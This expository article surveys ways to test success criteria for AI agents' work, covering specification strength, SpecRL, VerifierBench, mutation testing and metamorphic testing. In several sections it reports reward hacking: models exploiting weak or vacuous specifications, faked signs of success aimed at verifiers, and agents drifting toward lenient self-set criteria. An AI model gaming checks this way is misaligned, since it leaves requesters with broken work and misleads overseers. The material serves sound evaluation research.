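The weak specification rejects one of the four wrong outputs and the stronger one rejects three. If the stronger one also required the result for an empty array to be −1, it would reject all four.

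The weak specification accepts 99 for the empty array because its precondition excludes that input, and a specification doesn't constrain the output for inputs it excludes. Narrowing a precondition therefore weakens the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme example in which the postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but the precondition excluded every input the program needed to handle. The paper recommends separately measuring how many of the required inputs a precondition admits. Because the example was constructed, it shows that this fault is possible but doesn't show that models often make it.

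With such a precondition, the script that merged the club's contact list by email address could pass verification. If the specification covered only lists in which no two people share an address, a verifier could prove that the script keeps everyone. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the club's list.

### A reward for ruling out wrong outputs

SpecRL trains a model to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. Before training, another model proposes inputs for each program, and the system runs the program on them to get the real outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. A third model looks for weaknesses that these tests would miss, and the system adds tests for them. Each program has about twelve wrong outputs on average.

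During training, a specification earns 0.05 points if the system can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if the program provably satisfies it. It can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The weak specification for the array program would score 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. If the reward depended only on verification, they would score the same and training would not favour the stronger one.

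On this scale, a specification consisting only of "true" would otherwise earn 0.50 for passing verification, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20. A model might therefore learn to write empty specifications instead of attempting real ones. To prevent this, the researchers give openly vacuous specifications zero points. They also give zero to any answer that changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

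The researchers tested the trained models on 232 programs based on contest problems. The table shows results for their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters and had eight tries at each program. The comparison reward, based on *Re:Form*, gives credit for strength only if the new specification is provably at least as strong as an existing reference specification.

| Training | Programs with a verified specification | Wrong outputs rejected |
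|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Added reward for matching or exceeding a reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Added SpecRL reward | 16.8% | 27.0% |

Asking for stronger specifications led to more verified programs because, when one part of a program calls another, Dafny checks the caller against the specification of the part it calls, not against the code. If that specification is weak, the verifier can't prove that the caller works. The absolute figures remain low, and most wrong outputs still get through.

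A weak reference specification can also hold back a model trained against it. In one case, a program searches a list for an item and returns true or false. The reference said only that if the program returns true, the item is in the list, so a program that always returned false would have satisfied it. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against references wrote a specification that added a condition about the first item and rejected five. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned the full score, and training did not reward further improvement. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that required the program to return true exactly when the item is in the list, and this rejected all eight.

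When the researchers stopped awarding points for verification in a smaller model's training and rewarded only the rejection of wrong outputs, the share it rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but it produced fewer verified specifications than before reinforcement learning. A specification that forbids every output rejects all the wrong ones, so a test for weakness needs to be paired with a test that the specification still allows correct outputs.

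### An exact description of a faulty program

Soundness and completeness measure how well a specification matches a program, so they can't show whether the program does what people wanted. If the program is faulty, a sound and complete specification describes the fault exactly, and the verifier certifies the faulty program. The contact list script would satisfy a specification requiring one record for each email address. The script never produces the correct list of 940 records, so under SpecRL's method a specification could earn credit for rejecting that list. Regression tests recorded from faulty code have the same problem.

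This is not a problem for SpecRL's stated purpose, which is to describe existing code. But checking a specification against what the requester intended requires examples from outside the program, as checking tests does.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models each write a specification for every problem in a standard collection of 164 programming problems with trusted solutions. To pass, a specification had to accept all the correct outputs, about 756 per problem on average, and reject all ten wrong ones, which the researchers obtained by planting small faults in the trusted solutions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed on 1.22%.

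These scores understate the quality of the specifications. A specification counted as accepting an output only if a model also wrote a machine-checked proof that it did. When experts wrote the specifications, the best model completed all the proofs for only 30.49% of the problems. A proof may therefore have failed because the prover was too weak, rather than because the specification was wrong.

### When training finds the weak specifications

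A model can exploit a weak specification it did not write. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write Dafny programs to satisfy specifications supplied with the tasks. Its average score on tasks kept out of training rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five of those tasks at successive stages of training. Many were short, and they increasingly followed fixed templates. Some postconditions were so weak that a program could satisfy them without attempting the task. Others relied on a helper function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it. The verifier had worked correctly throughout, because the programs satisfied their specifications.

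Only the first kind of specification, which accepted programs that ignore their input, was weak. Testing it on wrong outputs like those in *SpecRL* would have exposed the weakness, because it would have accepted many of them. The same test wouldn't have flagged the second kind, which could be perfectly precise. Those programs would have given a requester the right answer, but the model learned little from writing them.

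For a second run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering left 1,149. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. The two runs used different tasks, and the filter also removed trivial ones, so the lower scores don't show how much of the first run's gain came from exploiting specifications. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts finished training with a success rate of 31.1%.

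### Older forms of the same test

Checking a criterion with deliberate errors is much older than language models. Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to". The tester runs the same tests on every copy. If any test fails on a copy, the tests have detected its fault. The mutation score is the share of faults the tests detect, and each undetected fault is an example of bad work that they would approve.

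Developers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, more often than the mutation score. Hossain and Dwyer point out in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) that tests can reach 100% coverage without checking any results. To detect a fault, a test must run the faulty code, the fault must cause an error inside the program, the error must reach the output, and the test oracle must recognise that output as wrong. Coverage measures only the first of these steps, while the mutation score depends on all four.

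Suppose a correct script merges contact records only if both the name and the birth date match, and a tester plants a fault that makes it merge by email address instead. The correct version produces 940 records and the faulty one produces 925, so both pass a test that requires at least 900. The test is too weak because it misses a fault that would make 15 people disappear from the records.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing, since the tester has to rerun the tests for every planted fault. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them, and someone has to separate these from real gaps in the tests. The method also assumes that a competent programmer's program is close to correct even when it is wrong, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues state in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. That assumption fits slips better than misunderstandings.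 For example, small changes to the agent's original script might never include the correct rule for deciding which records belong to the same person.

Hardware engineers developed a related test for model checking, in which a tool automatically checks whether a design satisfies a stated property. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never generates a request satisfies this property even if it cannot send acknowledgments, and engineers call such a pass vacuous.

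A vacuity check replaces part of the property and runs the tool again. In this example, it can replace "is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" with a condition that is always false. Every request must then be followed by something impossible, so the new property can hold only if there are no requests. If the design still passes, the part about acknowledgments did not affect the original result. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the general aim as finding properties that can be strengthened without making them fail.

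Mutation testing changes the program, while vacuity checking changes the specification. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) covers changes to circuits and to their specifications in one theory. If a design still passes after someone damages it, the specification overlooks the damaged part. When the specification is made stricter instead, a design that still passes may have met the original too easily.

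It is less clear how often a vacuous pass matters. IBM researchers reported in 1997, according to Gurfinkel and Chechik, that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Not every vacuous pass by an agent is a problem either. An agent that must ask permission before deleting a file obeys the rule vacuously if it deletes nothing. That is fine if its task was to write a summary, but suspicious if its task was to clear out a folder.

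### Verifiers that reject good work

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success criteria were too weak or too strict. Agents received a task's instructions and environment and wrote a program to judge other agents' solutions, rather than solving the task themselves. The 222 tasks involve choosing the right calls to software tools, changing the state of an environment such as a shop's database, or repairing code.

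The researchers then ran each verifier on solutions its author had not seen. Of the 4,993 solutions, 1,566 were valid, including a reference solution for each task, versions with harmless changes in presentation, and versions that reached the goal by another route. The 3,427 invalid solutions included unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, such as faked signs of success.

For each task, Yin and colleagues calculated the percentage of valid solutions the verifier accepted and the percentage of invalid ones it rejected. They averaged each percentage across tasks, added the two averages and subtracted 100. A perfect verifier scores 100. One that accepts everything scores 0 (100 + 0 − 100), as does one that rejects everything (0 + 100 − 100). A verifier that crashes or is missing gets no credit for either kind of solution.

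All 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The table shows six of them, including the highest and lowest on each measure:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
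| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

On average, the models' verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions for tool-call tasks, 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks that changed an environment's state. A tool call may have few valid alternatives to the reference answer, whereas an agent can often reach the same database state by several routes.

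Verifiers' resistance to attacks was a poor guide to their quality. On tasks that changed an environment's state, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. They would have been rated excellent if they had been tested only with attacks.

These results come from running all 19 models in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in Claude Code, reaching 66.2, the highest score in the study, but GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses differed in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and each combination had only one set of verifiers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

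### Auditing the answers

A benchmark for verifiers needs correct answers of its own. Yin and colleagues took their tasks from existing agent benchmarks, each with its own verifier, and put those verifiers and the test solutions through six checks:

1. They ran the original verifier on every solution and compared its verdict with the label they had assigned. They settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements.
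2. They ran it again from the same starting state to see if the verdict changed.
3. They traced every verdict to the exact solution and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. They looked for solutions that gave the verifier identical information but had opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the solutions would expose three trivial verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
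6. They changed one condition at a time in the original verifier and confirmed that at least one solution then received a different verdict.

The last check applies mutation testing to a verifier. If removing a condition makes no visible difference, the test solutions don't show whether a new verifier needs that condition.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in benchmarks that other researchers had published. Thirty-five of these tasks shared a program that counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the verifier opened a web page to check for a forbidden alert, and treated a browser that failed to start as proof that there was no alert. Three code-repair tasks had errors in how they read test results, including a rule that gave full marks when the test report was empty. These faults allowed vacuous passes. Five more tasks had answer keys that conflicted with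 their own rules about optional settings.

A label can pass the audit and still be wrong. If the original verifier and the researchers misread a requirement in the same way, they would agree on the wrong answer.

### Why the verifiers were so strict

Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In records for nine of the models, such verifiers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the solutions each model wrongly rejected. They also make a model look better at catching bad work, because they reject every invalid solution.

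In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Astra, Yin and colleagues generated four sets of 222 verifiers, using two harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. In each set, 68 to 75 verifiers rejected everything. Their published figures imply that the remaining verifiers accepted at least 92% of valid solutions and rejected roughly 89% to 93% of invalid ones. For this model, the gap between the two average rates therefore comes mainly from about a third of the verifiers rejecting everything, rather than from all of them being slightly too strict.

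The researchers studied 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers in detail to find out what had gone wrong. Each imposed a condition that was not part of the task. In a customer-service task, the agent had to submit a credit card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that looked up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. In a shop task, a verifier had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list did not include headphones, so it counted only two.

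The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but these tests missed the errors. In eight of the 16 cases, the agent tried only solutions that its unjustified condition happened to allow. For example, one verifier for a code repair rejected changes to a certain type of file, but the agent's sample repair changed a different file. Testing more samples of that kind would not have exposed the error. Testing more bad solutions would not have exposed it either, because rejecting a bad solution looks correct even if the verifier does it for the wrong reason.

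In the other eight cases, the agent never saw its verifier accept any solution. Each agent admitted this in its final message, but its criterion was still useless. The agents had a budget of 20 runs in the task's environment for both exploring it and testing the verifier, and some used up the budget before testing whether the verifier would accept a solution.

Higher reasoning effort made this shortage worse, raising the number of agents that exhausted the budget from 4 to 77 out of 127 in one harness and from 21 to 98 in the other. Overall scores changed by only 0.5 and −1.3 points. The researchers chose the 16 verifiers to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split between the two causes doesn't show how common each is.

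### Testing in both directions

Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should trace every condition in a verifier to something in the task. It should then test each condition with one solution that varies something the task permits and another that breaks one requirement. The agent should also save part of its budget for testing the final version, and record a test that couldn't run as unresolved, not as a failure of the solution. The researchers did not test whether this advice improves verifiers.

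The same approach works for the contact list. The table applies four possible criteria to five finished lists:

| Finished list | No two records share an email address | At least 900 records | Identical to a stored correct file | Each original combination of name and birth date appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 940 records | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Correct, in another order | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
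| Faulty, 925 records | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Original list, 1,000 records | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the last criterion gives the right verdict on all five lists. The stored-file criterion seems correct until someone tests it on the same records in a different order, so one correct example isn't enough. Even the last criterion could be too strict, because if two records for the same person spelled the name differently, it would require the finished list to keep both. The tests would reveal this only if someone thought to include such a case.

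### Do agents set lenient criteria?

VerifierBench suggests that agents don't always set lenient criteria. When agents judged other agents' work, their most common serious mistake was to reject everything. They still let through 3.7% to 20.8% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, though in some of these cases the verifier crashed or gave no valid verdict.

However, the agents in this experiment had nothing to gain from leniency, because they did not submit solutions of their own and no reward depended on a solution passing. An agent that sets the criterion for its own work has a reason to look for a mistake when the criterion is too strict, because its work fails, but nothing prompts it to look again when the criterion is too lenient and its work passes. Repeated revision would therefore tend to remove strict criteria and keep lenient ones, much as test generators discard tests that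 fail on the current code. *VerifierBench* does not measure this effect.

A criterion can also accept the solution its author expected and reject others that are equally valid. The verifier that rejected changes to certain files would have passed a repair in the expected place, even though it rejected other valid repairs. In training, such a verifier would teach a model one method and penalise equally good alternatives. A verifier that rejects everything would waste the task, but it would do less to mislead a model trained with GRPO, which learns nothing when every attempt at a task gets the same reward.

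The damage from each error also depends on how often agents succeed. Suppose a verifier accepts 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, roughly as GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did on average. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are valid, it accepts 337 valid solutions and 27 invalid ones, so 93% of what it accepts is valid. If the task is harder and only 100 attempts are valid, the same verifier accepts about 67 valid solutions and 49 invalid ones, so only 58% of what it accepts is valid, even though it still rejects 94.6% of invalid solutions.

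## Can work be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

Testing a criterion on good and bad work requires someone to know which is which, and for many tasks nobody does. If the club already had a correct list of its 940 people, it would not need an agent to produce one. Metamorphic testing works around this by having a tester run the same program on several related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, without knowing what any of them should be.

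*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. One example is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the target. The paper's faulty version discards one entry too many whenever it moves to the right-hand half. If it searches 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25, it still returns the correct position, the sixth. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, which must be in the fifth and seventh positions. The program reports that neither is in the list, which exposes the fault.

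*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with the usual textbook example, the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12 radians. Few people could say whether that is right, but sin(x) equals sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should return the same value, apart from rounding, for π − 12 (about −8.858). The source input is 12, the follow-up input is π − 12, and the rule connecting their outputs is a metamorphic relation.

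A 2018 review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function, involving two or more inputs and their outputs. Every correct program satisfies it, so a violation reveals a fault. A program that mistook radians for degrees would return 0.208 for the source input and −0.154 for the follow-up, and would fail. But an incorrect program can also satisfy the relation. One that always returned half the true sine would pass for every x, and its results would also stay between −1 and 1.

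Even simple relations can expose faults that other tests missed. The 2018 review describes one that revealed more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions.

### Four relations for the contact list

Suppose the requester can run the agent's script on altered copies of the club's list. The table shows the results of applying four relations to a correct merge, the agent's merge by email address, and two cruder failures. Each cell shows the number of records the script returns before and after the list is altered.

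| Change to the list | Expected effect on the count | Correct merge | Merge by email address | Script that changes nothing | Script that returns an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the records | None | 940 → 940, passes | 925 → 925, passes | 1,000 → 1,000, passes | 0 → 0, passes |
| Add ten new people with fresh addresses, one record each | Ten more | 940 → 950, passes | 925 → 935, passes | 1,000 → 1,010, passes | 0 → 0, fails |
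| Add a second copy of every record | None | 940 → 940, passes | 925 → 925, passes | 1,000 → 2,000, fails | 0 → 0, passes |
| Give two relatives who share an address separate addresses in all their records | None | 940 → 940, passes | 925 → 926, fails | 1,000 → 1,000, passes | 0 → 0, passes |

The agent's script passes the test of adding ten people because none of the newcomers shares an address with anyone. The last relation exposes the fault. Giving two relatives who share an address different addresses doesn't change how many people are on the list, but the faulty script stops merging those two and returns an extra record. The requester can run this check without knowing that the right total is 940, but they do need to find one pair of relatives with a shared address and to suspect that such pairs matter.

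Whoever picks the relation can therefore pick one the work is bound to satisfy. The agent could shuffle the records and truthfully report that its script had passed a metamorphic test. The requester could easily confirm this, but would learn almost nothing about whether anyone was missing.

One way to rank relations is to apply them to programs with planted faults, as in mutation testing, and count how many faults each relation exposes. Shuffling exposes none of the three faulty scripts, while each of the other relations exposes one. The ranking depends on which faults are planted. If many of the scripts merged by email address and none returned an empty list, the relation about relatives would rank well above the one about newcomers.

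Segura and colleagues also describe a relation's tightness, or how hard it is to satisfy by chance. The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) is tight, because two arbitrary numbers rarely match. A relation that only requires two outputs to differ is loose, because almost any two numbers satisfy it.

Testers can also combine relations. If the requester copies every record, then adds the ten newcomers and separates the two relatives, the count after merging should rise by exactly ten. A correct merge goes from 940 records to 950. The agent's script goes from 925 to 936, the script that changes nothing goes from 1,000 to 2,010, and the empty list stays empty, so this one test exposes all three faults. Segura and colleagues describe a case study in which combined relations usually exposed at least as many faults as the originals, provided the originals were about equally tight.

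A relation can also be so strict that it rejects correct work. One example is requiring the number of people to stay the same after deleting every email address. A careful merge might use the addresses to tell apart two people with the same name and birth date, so deleting the addresses could change the count.

### How many relations are enough?

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) asked computing students who had never used metamorphic testing to write relations for five small Java programs. After three hours of training, the students worked alone for up to 90 minutes on each program. The researchers discarded 11 invalid relations and tested the other 99 on 4,733 versions of the programs, each with one planted fault.

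The researchers compared the relations with two benchmarks. The lower one was the number of faults that random tests revealed by crashing the program. The upper one was the number they revealed when the researchers could compare every output with that of a correct program. A score of 0 means that the relations found no more faults than crashes did, and a score of 1 means that they found as many as the comparison did.

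Individual relations varied widely. Nineteen of the 99 scored at least 0.9, but 14 scored below 0.1, and two of those found nothing beyond crashes. Small groups did much better:

| Program's task | Relations written | Average number needed to score 0.9 | Average number of students needed to score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a point's nearest neighbours | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Simplify a finite automaton (a model of a machine with states) | 16 | 4 | 3 |
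| Pack items into several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 1 |
| Multiply two sparse matrices (grids of mostly zeros) | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Cover a set using few subsets | 18 | 6 | 1 |

The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code of two of the programs, before the researchers had planted any.

The choice of relations mattered as well as the number. Four people experienced with the method grouped the relations they thought were similar. Taking each relation from a different group exposed more faults on average than choosing at random, and the results were more consistent, but the increase in the average was not statistically significant for two of the five programs. With the contact list, a tester could give two unrelated people the same address and check that the count doesn't change. The agent's script would fail that test too, but a tester who already had the relation about relatives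 would learn little from it.

Segura and colleagues report that, in several studies, relations worked best when the follow-up input made the program behave as differently as possible from how it behaved on the source input. Separating two relatives should therefore be a better test than shuffling the contact list, because it changes one of the groups of records that the agent's script merges, while shuffling leaves those groups the same.

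The finding that three to six relations were enough may not carry over to an agent's work. Each program did one thing and had a clear specification, and every faulty version had a single small error. Liu and colleagues expect software with several functions to need more relations. The students were also testing other people's code, whereas an agent choosing relations for its own script may overlook the same thing it missed when writing it.

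Language models can already propose metamorphic relations from documentation, requirements or source code. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies, 34 of which used language models to help with metamorphic testing. A relation that a model derives from finished code may describe only what the code does, just as a regression test can.

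### Half a million tests on language models

Metamorphic testing is harder when inputs and outputs are in ordinary language, because it is often unclear whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations from earlier research. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated the sentiment of a text, or identified how two names in a text were related. Many relations required the same answer after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or a spelling mistake.

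The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers also had reference answers for the source inputs, so they could see how often a relation missed a wrong answer. The table gives approximate shares of all tests:

| Answer to the source input | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 11% |
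| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The relation still held in nearly three quarters of the tests where the source answer was wrong, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. In 11% of tests, the source answer was correct but the relation was violated. Many of these violations point to an error in the follow-up answer that comparing with the reference answer alone would have missed.

One of the relations that the models almost never violated concerned three sentences. If the first implies the second and the second implies the third, the model must not judge that the first contradicts the third. The relation ruled out only one of the model's three possible verdicts. The source answer was wrong in 27% of the tests of this relation, but the relation exposed almost none of these errors.

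Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about Chile's capital hard to understand. Other false alarms came from the program that compared answers, which sometimes failed to recognise two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent, or treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting when both correctly described how Charles II was related to Charles I. The researchers sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% does not estimate the share of real errors among all the violations they found.

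Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that the method is still worthwhile because a tester can write a relation once and apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations and watch for changes in the violation rate whenever they alter a model or prompt. False alarms do less harm here because a roughly constant number of them wouldn't hide a sudden rise in the rate. They matter more to a requester deciding whether to accept a single piece of work.

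### Comparing where agents end up

Two agents can reach the same result by different steps and describe it in different words. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) therefore defines relations over the final state of the environment instead of the agent's text. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given date for a passenger named Bob. The database lists two flights, priced at 500 and 300. However the request is worded, the run should end with a confirmed reservation for Bob on the cheaper flight.

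Gupta describes nine kinds of change to a request, including synonyms, reordered instructions, different date formats, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. None should affect the outcome. The experiments covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two agent designs and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, totaling 1,280 runs.

Gupta tested agents on tasks in their original wording and at two levels of rewording. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of tasks with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier rewording. The design implies 160 runs at each level, so the drop amounts to 14 extra failures. With GPT-4o, the completion rate fell similarly, from 95.0% to 88.8%. Both models are old and the tasks are short, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

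Gupta also made tools fail during some runs, since a temporary fault shouldn't change the final state either. In a separate comparison, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts, and 93.75% when services instead refused requests for arriving too quickly. Some agents gave up when they could have waited and tried again.

These experiments measure how well agents cope with changes, but they don't show that relations can replace a known answer. Each task came with a program that checked the final state against its expected contents to determine whether the run had succeeded. A requester without such a program could still give the agent the same task in two wordings, starting from identical copies of the database, and compare the results. If only one final state is right and the results differ, at least one run is wrong. Matching results may still contain the same mistake,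 as often happened with the language models.

Requiring identical final states would also cause false alarms when a task has several good solutions. If two flights cost 300, the agent could book either, so a better relation would compare the prices. Other relations could require a specific change in the outcome. If the requester adds a flight at 250 to the copy of the database, the agent should switch to it. An agent that always booked the first flight in the list might give consistent results under every rewording, but it would fail this test unless the new flight came first.

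### When running the task again is difficult

Two runs of an agent can differ even when the request is the same. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can give different outputs for identical prompts, even at settings meant to make them deterministic. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs whatever the wording, 18% of pairs of runs will contain one success and one failure (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Such a pair shows that one result is wrong, but not that the wording caused the error.

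To find out whether the wording matters, a tester has to compare success rates over many runs. Segura and colleagues describe a version of the method for programs with random behaviour, called statistical metamorphic testing. It applies the relation to the distribution of outputs instead of to a single pair. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% with 80% probability would take roughly 140 independent runs with each wording.

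Repeating the same test doesn't reliably separate real errors from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the failures they had inspected by hand, 21% of the genuine errors recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input. If an alteration changes the meaning of a question, the model may correctly answer it differently from the original in every run.

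The time and money needed depend on what the tester has to run again. The contact list script takes seconds, so a requester could try dozens of relations without using the agent again. If the agent had merged the records one by one through a website, every follow-up would require a complete new run. ReliabilityBench's 480 runs cost $0.12 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $9.77 with GPT-4o, but these tasks took only a few tool calls each. If a task takes an agent a day, testing even three relations would add three days of agent work, although the runs could happen in parallel.

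Some actions can't be repeated just to check them. A second run of the flight task would buy Bob another ticket, and an agent that had emailed the club's members couldn't send the message again to see whether it chose the same recipients. Chen, Cheung and Yiu anticipated part of this problem in 1998. They allowed follow-up tests to modify a database during development, but not once the program was in use.

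A requester can sometimes run the follow-ups on a copy, as with the contact list, or in a simulated booking service. The test then covers only what the copy or simulation reproduces, so a simulation that never sells out won't show what the agent does when the last seat is taken. The requester can also have the agent prepare an action without carrying it out. For example, the requester could compare the recipients the agent selects under two wordings before it sends anything, though this would not reveal a fault in the sending itself.

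## Can success criteria be learned from records of past work?

A requester who has never thought about relatives sharing an email address won't write a metamorphic relation that covers this case, but records of earlier work may show what the requester overlooked. Specification mining infers a specification from code or records of past behaviour. Researchers developed it for software because programmers rarely write formal specifications.

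### Rules that held every time

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, which are properties that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. The user runs a program on many inputs while added code records the values of its variables. Daikon applies a fixed list of rule types to those variables, for example that a variable never changes, stays within a range or never exceeds another variable, and checks each resulting candidate against the records. It discards a candidate after a single counterexample and reports those that survive enough checks.

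One of the test programs came from a textbook and added up the numbers in an array. After 100 runs on random arrays, Daikon had recovered the textbook's rule that the result equals the sum of the array. It also found that the array's stated length matches its real length, a rule that the program needs but the textbook had left out. Daikon also reported that the length is always between 7 and 13, which was true only because the researchers had generated arrays of those lengths. That rule disappeared when they used more varied arrays.

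The same thing can happen with contact lists. Suppose the club secretary has already merged four other lists correctly by hand:

| List | Records before | Records after | Different birth dates before | Different birth dates after | Email addresses shared by two finished records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 111 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| B | 64 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
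| D | 210 | 196 | 193 | 193 | 0 |

A miner might consider the rule that merging always removes at least one record, but list C is a counterexample. Two other candidate rules fit all four lists. One is that the number of different birth dates stays the same, which is true as long as every birth date was entered correctly. The other is that no two finished records share an email address. This rule fits only by coincidence, because none of the four lists included relatives with a shared address, and it accepts the faulty list of 925 records and rejects the correct one.

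More lists would help. If one list in ten includes relatives who share an address, four lists have a 66% chance of including no such relatives (0.9⁴). It would take 29 lists to bring that chance below 5%.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a statistical filter for coincidences. Daikon estimates how likely a rule would be to appear by chance in random data, and reports the rule only if that probability is low enough. The filter can't correct for tests that all avoid the same case. In one example, Daikon reported that a data structure never contained an empty item, but only because the tests had never put one in. Ernst and colleagues still consider such a rule worth reading because it reveals a gap in the tests.

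A verifier can check whether a mined rule holds for every possible input. One verifier proved more than 95% of the rules Daikon mined for a set of Java programs. Like a regression test, such a proof only shows what the program does, which may not be what anyone wanted it to do.

### Rules about the order of steps

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a way to learn the order in which programs should use an interface, a set of operations that other software provides. A server, for example, has to open a socket (an endpoint for network connections), give it an address and start listening. It then accepts connections, reads and writes data, closes each connection, and finally closes the socket.

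Their system records the operations a program calls and their input and output values. It links each operation that produces a value to the later ones that use it, then extracts small groups of linked operations. It replaces specific values with standard names, so the same pattern looks identical whether it involves connection 8 or connection 10. A learning program combines the groups into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows showing which operation may come next. The system then removes the arrows that the recorded runs rarely followed, and a person inspects what is left.

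The method assumes that most recorded behaviour is correct. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, puts it as a maxim: "Common behavior is correct behavior." If the assumption holds, a miner can learn a correct rule even from a faulty program. The example server fails to close its socket under one rare condition, so most of its runs show the calls in the right order. A verification tool can then use the mined rule to find the bug.

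Mistakes were less rare in an experiment with programs for the X11 windowing system. The miner was meant to learn a rule about copying and pasting, which says that a program claiming ownership of the selected text must pass on the time of the event that triggered the claim. The miner couldn't find this rule from all the programs' records together, because there were few records and several broke the rule.

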